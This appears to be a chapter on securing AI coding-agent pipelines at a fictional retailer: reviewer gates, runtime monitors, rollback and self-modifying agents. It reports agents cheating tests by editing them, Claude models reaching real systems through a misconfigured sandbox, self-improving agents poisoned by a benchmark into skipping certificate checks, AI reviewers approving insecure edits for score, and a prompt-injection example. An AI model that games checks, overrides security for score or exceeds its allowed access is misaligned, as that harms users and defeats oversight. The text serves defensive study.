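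Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another reviewer. If Chloe replaces the third reviewer with a test that catches half of the invisible flaws and nothing else, the share released falls from 10.7% to 8.6%, even though the test finds fewer kinds of flaw than the reviewer did. Running the program as two different customers is one such check, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a missing line.

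Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of sound changes and any refusal blocks the release, three independent reviewers will block about 14% of sound changes. At the retailer, that would be about 21 a week, and people under pressure would soon get used to overruling the reviewers.

Letting reviewers discuss a change can make them less independent. Roy examined 23 discussions among models from three companies, mostly about designs and code. All of them ended in agreement, and none concluded that the team should not build what was proposed. He regards this as a warning sign. The models sometimes corrected one another, but disagreements often ended with one model giving in, and the first to speak tended to define the problem for the others. In his pipeline, the models now write their opening views without seeing the others', and someone must argue against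 a proposal before it can go ahead. For a release decision, it is simpler to collect separate verdicts and send disagreements to a person.

### Matching the gates to the risk

Chloe can now divide the changes by what they affect. The threat-model diff is one trigger for closer review, but it would not have flagged the invoice query, so she adds rules based on which files and data a change touches.

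| Risk | Examples | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wording, layout, documentation | Regression tests and static analysis, with a person reading a random sample |
| Medium | A new feature inside one trust zone, or a faster query on customers' records | The same automated gates, plus hidden tests and one AI reviewer |
| High | Login, access rules, payments, encryption, or a new flow across a trust boundary | All of these, plus a second AI reviewer from another company and a person who reads the code and can explain it |

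A program should assign the risk level from the files, permissions and data involved. The coding agent's own title or description is unsafe to rely on, since the agent that broke the invoice page honestly described its change as a speed improvement. The program would have rated that change medium risk because the query reads customers' records, and a hidden test would then have requested another customer's invoice.

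If ten of the 150 changes are high risk and a person needs 40 minutes to read each one, reading them takes less than seven hours a week. Reading all 150 as carefully would take 100 hours. These numbers are illustrative, and a bank would have more high-risk changes than a retailer. A company without enough people to read its high-risk changes should release them more slowly rather than classify them as lower risk, which would only hide the shortage.

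Large changes are harder to classify by risk. If an agent rewrites a page, updates three packages and alters the login code in one request, the whole change should be handled according to its riskiest part. Asking agents to submit separate changes makes each one easier to understand and lets the low-risk ones go ahead. The comparison with the last approved threat model still has to cover all the changes together.

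### When a check of the checker expires

Chloe tested the AI reviewer before she let it block releases, but the results of that test can also go out of date. According to Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, a provider can replace the model without changing the product's name, while the reviewer keeps returning findings as usual. A new prompt or a different route to the model can also change what the reviewer catches. Sometimes the company changes its own policy, and the reviewer is still good enough to give advice but no longer good enough to block or admit a release.

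They propose tying each piece of evidence about the reviewer to the exact setup that produced it, including the model, prompt and repository. If any part of that setup changes, the old evidence no longer counts. The reviewer's status is then "inconclusive" until there is new evidence, and a written policy determines whether to hold each code change or release it under a recorded exception. Chloe could hold high-risk code changes and release low-risk ones.

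Lupo and colleagues tried this with RepoAudit, an AI tool that searches code for bugs, using 80 stored runs split between two OpenAI models. When they switched from one model to the other, their system withdrew the earlier evidence and reported an inconclusive status. Applying a stricter policy to the same evidence changed a pass with exceptions to a fail. Updating the status took about a thousandth of a second for one gate and at most 1.62 seconds for 1,000 gates, within their five-second limit.

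The experiment measured only how quickly the status changed, not whether RepoAudit finds flaws. The method also depends on someone recording that the model has changed, and a provider may not announce it. Chloe therefore needs to test the reviewer directly, both on a schedule and after known changes.

She can test the reviewer by planting flaws in a private copy of the code. Suppose she plants 50, the reviewer normally finds 80% of them, and she suspends it whenever it finds fewer than 34. A reviewer that still finds 80% will be suspended by chance in about 1.4% of tests, while one whose rate has fallen to 60% will fail about 84% of the time. Running the test every night would make a long undetected decline unlikely but would also cause about five false suspensions a year.

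The Kitchen Loop plants errors in a similar way. One group was market signals that were true but out of date or of little value. For more than 70 rounds, the quality checks caught only a third of them. A panel of three AI models gave inconsistent results. Roy solved the problem with fixed rules, and the checks then caught them all. But the rules described the kinds of error in the test, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the checks would catch new kinds. Chloe should keep replacing her planted flaws and include some based on real incidents.

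### Cheating that could spread among agents

A gate can also become less reliable because agents find ways around it. Roy warns that models often cheat to pass a test, for example by changing the test or by writing a separate script that passes it while the product goes untested. Agents that share notes or read one another's messages could copy such a trick and use it on other tasks.

If one coding agent gets a change through by weakening a test, and the others can see that it worked, the retailer may soon have many such changes. Reviewing agents that read the coding agents' messages might also become more lenient. Either effect would undermine any calculation that treats agents' failures as independent.

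Refusing the cheat may not be enough, because an agent that saw the attempt could still try a variation. It seems safer to keep the example away from other agents. Reviewing agents can start each job in a new session that contains the code and the requirements but not the coding agents' conversations. When someone discovers a cheat, Ben can close the sessions in which agents saw it and remove it from the notes that agents reuse, while keeping the full record where only people can read it. Chloe's planted flaws need the same care, because a coding agent that sees one pass the gate could copy it.

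## Monitoring the running software, undoing changes and repairing flaws

Some harmful changes will pass every gate. In the earlier calculation, three reviewers with a shared blind spot still let through about eight serious flaws a year at the retailer's pace. Other failures begin after release, for example when a supplier changes its service or someone widens a permission by hand. The retailer therefore has to monitor the software while customers use it and be able to undo or repair whatever goes wrong.

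### Six things to watch

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while the software runs, whether a stated requirement or assumption still holds. Krentsel and colleagues want one for every important requirement and assumption that a program can observe. Monitoring assumptions can give an earlier warning, because they may fail before the software visibly misbehaves. If the courier's folder starts accepting logins from an unknown company, the retailer can close it before anyone copies a file.

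Each monitor needs an owner and a response agreed in advance, such as halting a release, limiting it to fewer users, switching to a fallback or restoring the previous version. The retailer's staff could divide the work as follows.

| What to watch | Check on the invoicing service | Owner | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated requirement | Every five minutes, one test customer requests another's invoice and must get a refusal | Ana | Take the invoice page offline |
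| Assumption about the environment | The old courier folder still holds no personal data | Ana | Close the folder to outsiders |
| Permissions | Live accounts have only the permissions in the approved threat model | Ben | Revoke the extra permission |
| Data flows | Every observed connection appears in the approved threat model | Ana | Block the new connection |
| Dependencies | No package in use has a newly published vulnerability | Ben | Update the package or switch off the feature that needs it |
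| Deployed code | The running program's hash matches the signed build record | Chloe | Stop releases and redeploy the approved build |

The permission check has to read the live system, because an administrator can change a permission there without touching any file in the repository.

A response can start automatically if a false alarm would do little harm, which is usually true of revoking an unexpected permission. Taking the invoice page offline by mistake would do more harm, and an attacker who learned what triggers the shutdown could use the monitor to cause one. Ana might require the test to fail twice in a row before the page goes offline.

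### From an incident back to the requirements

Krentsel and colleagues' outer loop has five steps, in which people use evidence from deployed software to revise what the agents work from. Suppose the monitor in the first row reports that one test customer has read another's invoice.

1. Ana preserves the evidence. Before anyone restores the old version, she saves the running program, its configuration, the request logs and the provenance record. Restoring first might destroy the logs that show whose invoices strangers have read.
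2. The team works out what was wrong. It may be the code, the requirements, the assumptions about the environment, the tests or a safeguard such as a permission.
3. The owners revise whatever was wrong.
4. The agents produce a new version, which goes through all the gates again.
5. Chloe releases it in stages, with limited exposure, written conditions for stopping and a tested way back.

The second step determines the repair.

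| Diagnosis | Example | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| The code breaks a written requirement under conditions the tests were meant to cover | The access rule is written down, but a query ignores it | Correct the code and add a test |
| The written requirements allow something the company rejects | The request mentions speed but not whose invoice a customer may see | Write the rule down and test for it |
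| Real conditions differ from the assumed ones | Tests assume one customer per device, but shoppers share tablets in the stores | Correct the assumption, the tests and the monitors, and the code if necessary |

An incident can have several causes, as the invoice fault did. If the retailer only put the missing condition back into the query, an agent could remove it again the next time someone asked for a faster page.

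Krentsel and colleagues also want teams to record each lesson with its evidence, scope, owner and the circumstances that should prompt a review. Otherwise lessons pile up and start to conflict. For instance, an agent might learn to double its waiting time because an outside service is slow, and keep the longer wait long after the service has improved.

The first step depends on logs that go back far enough. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days could not find out how such an attacker got in.

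### How many requests reveal a fault

In a staged release, a growing share of users receives the new version while the rest keep the old one. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 30,000 requests. As a rule of thumb, a fault that affects a fraction *p* of requests needs about 3/*p* requests to reach that chance.

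Suppose the invoicing service receives 100,000 requests a day, spread evenly.

| Share of requests sent to the new version | Time at this stage | Total requests so far | Chance that the fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 day | 11,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 9 hours | 30,000 | 95% |

A team that expanded the release from 1% of users to everyone after a first day without problems would have learned almost nothing about this fault. The small first stage is useful against more common faults. If one request in ten fails and the team takes an hour to react, a full release produces about 420 failures in that hour, compared with about four at 1%.

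The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the fault when it happens. If one request in 1,000 already fails for other reasons, 30,000 requests will produce about 30 ordinary failures, give or take five or six, and three more will not stand out. Even if the team knows the normal failure rate exactly, it needs about 1.1 million requests, or 11 days of the service's entire traffic, for a 95% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Faults also cluster, so one that appears only in end-of-year invoices could stay hidden through any number of requests in June.

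Krentsel and colleagues recommend replaying old requests and then running a shadow deployment before real users see a new version. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users get only the old version's answers. If the retailer copied all its traffic, it would reach 30,000 requests in just over seven hours without giving any customer a wrong answer from the new version. Shadow deployment works best for requests that only read data, because a copied refund request must not pay out twice. It also needs the same isolation as a real release, since the shadow version handles real customers' records and could leak them.

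Releasing a change in stages protects less against security flaws than against ordinary faults. Even if only 1% of users can reach a faulty invoice page, any of them could read all the invoices if the page's database account can read the whole table. Chloe can reduce this risk by connecting the first stage to a copy of the database that contains only the records of customers in the test group.

If the retailer makes 150 changes a week and each release takes 57 hours, about 50 changes would be partly released at any time. The retailer would have to combine changes into batches, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a fault. If a batch of 20 contains one bad change and the fault is reproducible, repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates finds the bad change in at most five tests.

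### Faults that an error count cannot reveal

When the invoicing service connects to the bank, it checks the bank's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. Suppose an agent turns this check off because an expired certificate was making a test fail. Someone who can intercept the connection can now pose as the bank. But every genuine connection still works, so *p* is zero and the chance of seeing an error stays zero however many requests the service handles. The error rate may even fall.

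An active test can find this with one request. The retailer sets up a server with an invalid certificate, points the service at it and confirms that the service refuses to connect. Other security properties need similar tests, such as checking that the software refuses an expired login, an altered payment amount or a request for another customer's invoice. Chloe's gates already include some of these tests, but they should all also run against the live service with test accounts, because its configuration may differ from the pipeline's.

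### Penetration testing between releases

In a penetration test, people with the owner's permission attack a system to find out what a real attacker could achieve. They try to exploit possible weaknesses, which a scanner would only report. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) explains that a strong finding includes the attacker's starting access, the steps taken, the result and the conditions under which the attack works. The owner can then repeat the attack to check whether a repair worked.

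If the retailer commissioned one penetration test a year, its agents would make about 7,800 changes between tests. Continuous penetration testing spreads the work over the year. A program can repeat every previously successful attack on each new version. A new attack can be added whenever the threat-model diff shows a new route into the system, and skilled people can spend a few days each quarter looking for combinations that nobody has listed. A failed attack is weak evidence of security, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

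Attack tests on the parts of a system that use AI need to be repeated, because an attack may work only some of the time. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a framework, without measurements, that counts an attack as successful if it makes the AI act against the system's purpose, even if the attacker never breaks into a server. For example, someone might hide text in a complaint that persuades an AI support agent to close it unread. If the trick works 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 60% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

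AI agents can do much of this testing, but they need firm limits. According to Krentsel and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security evaluations and found three in which Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The retailer should therefore restrict its testing agents at the network level and tell them to stop if they find something that contradicts their instructions.

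### When going back fails

Restoring the previous version, or rolling back, is most reliable in the first minutes after a release and becomes harder once the new version has changed data. If a faulty version miscalculates the tax on 4,000 invoices, rolling back will restore the old program but leave the invoices wrong. The old program may not be able to read them if the new version stored them in a different format. A team can avoid the format problem by releasing the change in two parts. The first version writes both formats, and a later one drops the old format once the team no longer expects to roll back.

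Rolling back also cannot recover leaked information. Someone still has to revoke a stolen access key, and a criminal who has copied customers' addresses still has them. In both cases, the team may remove the new code within minutes and have most of the response still to do.

A faulty change is harder to undo once agents have merged others after it. The invoice fault went unnoticed for two weeks, during which agents would have merged about 300 other changes. Restoring the version from before the fault would undo all of them, including any security repairs. Reversing only the faulty change may break newer code that relies on it. By then it is usually safer to switch off the affected feature while repairing the current version. This requires a switch for each risky feature, built and tested beforehand.

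Attackers may also sabotage recovery. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups, which demand payment to restore a victim's systems, deleted backups from cloud storage. Mandiant advises keeping backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that does not allow changes. Coding agents should not have access to them. The only good evidence that a backup works is a recent rehearsal in which someone restored it.

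### Finding flaws and fixing them with AI

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026.

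Developers' counts of findings are weaker evidence of repair. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model for securing their software. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study by the security company VulnCheck, could link only 126 of them to CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The other findings may still be valid, since some may be awaiting a fix and maintainers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how many of the findings led to a repair.

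Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for AI in the repairs themselves. They searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for explicit traces of coding agents, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and matched these with the commits cited in GitHub's reviewed security advisories. They found 469 advisories with such traces. In 448, the commit itself credited an agent, and in the other 21 it only added instructions or settings for one. (They had to remove another 29 because the "Devin" in the commit was a person.)

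The share of advisories with traces of agents was at most 1.1% in every month until November 2025, but between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September 2026. The true share is probably higher, because many advisories cite no commit and some projects lose the labels when they merge. Agents also worked on serious problems, as 53.1% of the advisories with traces had a high or critical rating, compared with 50.3% of others from the same months. The study does not show whether the fixes worked. The agent also may not have written the repair, because a cited commit may contain a test or a copy of the fix for an older version.

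The best evidence on quality is therefore Surikov's experiment, in which 15% to 22% of AI repairs introduced a new type of scanner finding. Many such findings are harmless, but if a share *q* of repairs adds a flaw that also needs repair, clearing 100 flaws takes 100/(1 − *q*) repairs, or 125 if *q* is 20%. The extra work is manageable. The greater danger is that the team, which knew about the old flaw, may not notice the new one.

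Before accepting an AI's repair, the retailer can require a test that exploits the old version but fails to exploit the new one. A second agent, with no access to the first agent's reasoning, can try variations of the attack and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. A repair that only blocks the exact input in the bug report would pass the initial test but probably fail the second agent's checks.

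### Repair speed and attack speed

Estimates of how soon attackers exploit a published flaw vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Garrity's median is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Mandiant estimated that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before a patch was available.

The differences come at least partly from what each company counts. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws whose exploitation first became known in the first half of the year. About 23% of them were attacked on or before the day they were published and another 15% within a month, but 30% had been public for more than a year. Those old flaws raise the median, while a few flaws that spies used for months before anyone noticed can make a mean negative.

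Organisations are slow to repair flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a survey of breaches by the telecoms company Verizon found that the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as under attack. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for exploited flaws. AI makes these delays more dangerous, though it did not cause them, since Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

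In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to the NCSC, the agents work faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. They exploit no new kinds of weakness and are easy to detect for now, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Garrity found no such rise, but those data end in June, so the two accounts are compatible. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

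One campaign shows how quickly attackers can now use AI agents to exploit published flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, relays an account by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, one person directed several hundred AI agents at a print-management program with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into the first victim in under four hours and then compromised 395 organisations. Anyone who had patched within three days of the flaws becoming public would have escaped. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days, its shortest deadline.

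A three-day deadline conflicts with the staged release above, which takes more than two days to reach all customers. For an urgent repair, Chloe could test the repair on shadow traffic for seven hours and then release it to all customers at once, accepting a higher risk of breaking something. If that is too slow, Ana can switch off the affected feature first. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

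Patching deadlines don't protect against flaws that attackers find first. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Flaws in the retailer's own code have no disclosure date. An attacker's agent can find the faulty invoice page on the day it is released, so the retailer is exposed for as long as the flaw stays in the running software. That lifetime also determines the number of standing flaws. Once an attack is known, a manufacturer's legal reporting deadlines start.

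### Too many alerts

Suppose a monitor examines the retailer's 100,000 daily requests and wrongly flags one in 1,000. It will raise 100 false alarms a day, which will take more than eight hours to review at five minutes each. If there is one real attack a month, it will be hidden among about 3,000 false alarms. The test with two customers' invoices raises far fewer alarms, because it alerts Ana only when the software has broken a rule. Checks like this deserve priority over checks for unusual behaviour, though both are needed because unusual behaviour may reveal attacks that nobody has foreseen.

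Warnings from outside are also increasing. GitHub published 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. Its reviews fell behind from May. Segal and colleagues found that the median wait on the faster of the two main routes was 6.0 days, up from 0.4 days in the years before. GitHub's automatic alerts about vulnerable dependencies rely on these reviews, so a company that waits for an alert may learn of a flaw after attacks have begun. Ben can subscribe to the security announcements of the packages that matter most.

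Some security warnings are useless. VulnCheck found that AI-generated exploit code accounted for much of the growth in published exploits in 2025, and that some of it did not work. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how backlogs of reports forced some programmes that pay for vulnerability reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data transfer tool.

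CISA's criteria can help Ben decide what to patch first. They include whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much damage it would do and whether the system is open to the internet. Evidence of exploitation narrows the list greatly. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was only 1.4% of the number published. But it should not be the only criterion, because some companies will be attacked before there is any evidence that a flaw is being exploited.

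Low-priority alerts can't always wait. Mandiant found that in 2025 the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second criminal group was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. No person can respond that quickly, but an automatic response that is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting one server, gives someone time to investigate.

### Monitors with the author's blind spots

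Krentsel and colleagues suggest that the agents that write the software should also write its monitors. This is practical at 150 changes a week, but an agent that overlooks a requirement in the code will probably overlook it in the monitor too. For example, the agent that sped up the invoice page might add a monitor for loading time and errors, which would not detect that customers could read one another's invoices.

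They therefore want operators to review the monitors and add measurements from an independent source. The network's own records show where data went, regardless of what the program logged, and the courier can report what it received. Ana can also add an invented customer's record to the database and set an alarm for whenever anyone outside the test team reads it. She doesn't have to predict how an attacker might get in. Customers' complaints are another source, and someone should read them with security in mind.

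A monitor that never raises an alarm may be broken. Once a month, Chloe could deliberately break a rule harmlessly, for example by giving a test account an extra permission, and time how long the alert takes to reach Ben and how long he takes to respond. These drills also keep people in practice. Krentsel and colleagues cite research showing that automation leaves operators with only the rare, difficult cases and removes the routine work that prepared them for those cases. The coding agent should not have permission to edit the monitors or their alarm thresholds, and it should not be told about the drills in advance.

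## When the agent rewrites its own tools and instructions

Under Ben's permission table, the retailer's coding agent may not edit its own instruction files and settings, but editing such files is how a self-modifying agent improves. Such an agent usually keeps the same language model and changes only its scaffold, which is the program, tools and instructions around the model. A bad edit to the scaffold can do more harm than a bad edit to the invoicing service, because it can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, including its next edit to itself.

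### How an agent improves itself

Most self-modifying agents repeat the same cycle.

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, called a benchmark, and a program scores the results.
2. The agent reads the logs of its attempts and proposes an improvement to itself, such as a tool that changes single lines instead of whole files.
3. It makes the edit in a copy of its own code or instructions.
4. The program scores the edited copy on the benchmark.
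5. A rule decides whether to keep the copy and which version makes the next edit.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. It can choose any version in the archive as the parent of the next one, but it favours versions with high scores and few offspring. In one run of 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%.

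The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) has a simpler rule, under which the best version so far makes the next edit. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, define "best" by a utility for each task:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds).

Costs above $10 count as $10, and a task that runs out of time loses half its utility. Under this formula, an edit that saves a minute per task adds 0.05 to utility, as much as solving another 10% of the tasks. The formula doesn't measure security, so an agent that dropped a slow security check would gain utility. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, but their own benchmarks measured only capability.

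SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The rise was uneven, with one version scoring 27% between versions that scored 44% and 53%. Chance typically moves a score on 50 tasks by up to seven points, so always picking the top-scoring version will sometimes mean picking one that scored well by chance.

In the DGM, a fixed step written by the researchers turns the logs into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. Its gains on coding were similar to the DGM's, and it also improved at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing goals for training robots. Part of the improvement in predicting acceptances came from learning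 to answer in the required format.

| | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can edit | Its own code, tools and workflow | Its whole codebase, including prompts | The same, plus the procedure that proposes edits |
| Which version makes the next edit | One drawn from the archive by chance, weighted towards good scores | The best so far | One drawn from the archive by chance, weighted towards good scores |
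| What stays fixed | The model, the scoring, the choice of parent and the step that proposes edits | The model and the rule for choosing the best | The model, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parent |

Some systems leave less time to check changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a job, so there is no finished version to approve before the agent uses it.

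### MOSS, which learns from users' complaints

The DGM, SICA and Hyperagents are research systems that work on benchmark tasks. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-rewriting to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services. Many deployed assistants already rewrite their own notes and skills. MOSS also rewrites the source code that routes messages and manages sessions, where some faults can't be fixed by new instructions.

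MOSS collects conversations that went badly, which it finds by scanning recent sessions or through user complaints. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, then diagnoses the fault, plans a repair and reviews the plan, then writes and reviews the code. MOSS builds the new version, reruns the failed conversations in isolated containers and scores the answers. If the result is good enough, it asks the user for permission to switch. After the switch, it checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row succeed, MOSS keeps the new version. Otherwise, it restores the last version known to work.

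In the one published test of MOSS, a single round raised the average score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. These were the same tasks MOSS had just tried to improve on, so the result is weak evidence about any others. The researchers also set the permission step to approve automatically so that the test could run unattended.

The permission step and the rollback are sensible, but they protect availability more than security. The checks after the switch confirm that the program is running and responding, so an insecure version would also pass. The new version also inherits the user's stored credentials. Because users' complaints determine what MOSS fixes, a user who kept complaining about certificate warnings might get a version that ignores the warnings. Cai and colleagues did not test for this.

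### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Ken Thompson's 1984 attack, in which a compiler hides a back door in the login program, shows how a flaw can survive in a tool that builds its own successors. The attacker compiles the malicious code into the compiler once, then deletes it from the compiler's source. The compromised compiler puts the code back whenever it compiles the clean source.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling, which he developed further in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose a team has a compiler's source code *s*, a suspect program *A* supposedly produced by compiling *s* with itself, and an unrelated compiler *T*.

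1. It compiles *s* with *T* and gets *A*₁. This program differs from *A* in its machine instructions, because *T* translates differently, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
2. It compiles *s* again, this time with *A*₁, and gets *A*₂.
3. It compares *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, then *A* and *A*₁ are two translations of the same source and must produce identical output from identical input, so *A*₂ equals *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's additions, *A*₂ will lack them and won't match *A*. *T* can have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same additions. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *s*, so someone still has to read *s*.

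The method depends on compilers giving the same output every time, which coding agents don't do. Two honest agents with the same task will write different programs, so a difference between the programs doesn't show that either agent is contaminated. A self-modifying agent also has no equivalent of *s*, because its scaffold is the source and no separate document specifies what the scaffold should contain after the agent improves it. If the contamination came from the practice tasks, a second agent that learns from the same tasks may pick it up too.

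Ben can still compare behaviour by giving the new version and a trusted older one the same 30 tasks and running security tests on everything they write. But this covers only the properties that someone tests, whereas a bit-by-bit comparison covers every property of a program. It can also miss a problem by chance. If the new agent writes insecure code in one task out of 20, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that all 30 of its programs will be secure.

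### Practice tasks that teach a flaw

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could contaminate the DGM, SICA and Hyperagents in this way. The attacker controls the benchmark, including how it scores answers, but not the agent, its scaffold or its model. Someone could gain this control by publishing an attractive set of tasks or circulating an altered copy of a well-known one. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent write insecure code on tasks that neither require nor suggest it.

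The main experiment used tasks in which a program fetches data over an encrypted connection. Such a program should check the server's certificate, as the retailer's invoicing service does when it connects to the bank. The researchers set up the tests so that only programs that skipped the check could pass. The control benchmark used the same tasks, but secure programs passed. After a few rounds of self-modification, each agent did ten new tasks three times. These tasks all used ordinary servers with valid certificates.

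| System and model | Insecure solutions after the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SICA with Qwen3.5 | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| SICA with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in one run | No run reported |
| Hyperagents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| DGM with an altered prompt, Qwen3.5 | 30 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
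| DGM with an altered prompt, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, in both runs | 0 of 30, in both runs |
| DGM with an altered prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, in both runs | No run reported |

SICA and Hyperagents each wrote themselves a standing instruction to skip the check, then followed it even where there was no reason to skip it. The attack worked without any change to either agent. SICA became contaminated whichever of the two models it used, so swapping the model is not a reliable substitute for Wheeler's second compiler.

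The attack on the DGM failed until the researchers changed the system's prompt. The original prompt tells the agent to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular kinds of task. The DGM's developers had included this advice partly to prevent overfitting, in which an agent improves on the benchmark but not at the job, and it seems to have accidentally worked as a security control. An attacker who controls only the benchmark could not have changed the prompt, so the results show what the advice prevented but do not demonstrate a practical attack on the original system. Even with the altered prompt, two of the three models wrote no insecure solutions.

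The contamination also affected tasks that looked quite different from the benchmark. When the connection was a small part of a larger job, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates, contaminated agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never skipped it.

Other flaws were harder to teach. When a benchmark encouraged agents to skip the signature check on login tokens, 43 of 48 solutions from the altered DGM were insecure, compared with 35 of 48 from Hyperagents and 15 of 48 from SICA. Teaching agents to insert a back door worked only on the altered DGM, in one of two runs, and 12 of 30 solutions in that run contained one.

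The experiments show that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is. Most setups were run only once or twice. Every task in the poisoned benchmark taught the same flaw, and nobody knows whether a few bad tasks among hundreds of good ones would have the same effect. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be more or less resistant. Roesner and Kohno know of nobody who uses these three systems to write production code, and they report no such attack in practice.

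### Trying to remove the contamination

Roesner and Kohno tested whether the contamination lasts, as Thompson's back door does, by letting one contaminated agent from each system keep modifying itself on a different benchmark. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to neutral tasks were still insecure.

| Further practice on | Altered DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark, for comparison | 29 | 30 | 29 |
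| The clean benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to undo this poison | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because it gave the agents no reason to drop the instruction. A program that skips the check still fetches the page, so it passes. The general security benchmark did include a task on certificates, but its wording didn't mention encrypted connections. The agents often solved it without applying the bad instruction, so they kept that instruction for tasks that did mention them.

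Only the benchmark built with knowledge of the poison helped, and it fully removed the contamination in only one of the three systems. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA rewrote it to apply only in special cases, so the code was secure but part of the instruction remained. The DGM added a secure tool but kept the insecure one and still used it sometimes. A company that doesn't know what its agent has learned could not build such a benchmark, so going back to an earlier version is safer.

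### Reviewers who gave way to the score

In SICA, a committee of three AI reviewers examines each proposed edit, and it approved the insecure ones. In the runs with Qwen3.5, all three reviewers supported skipping the check in every case because that raised the score, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposes edits called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the insecure instruction remained in the final version.

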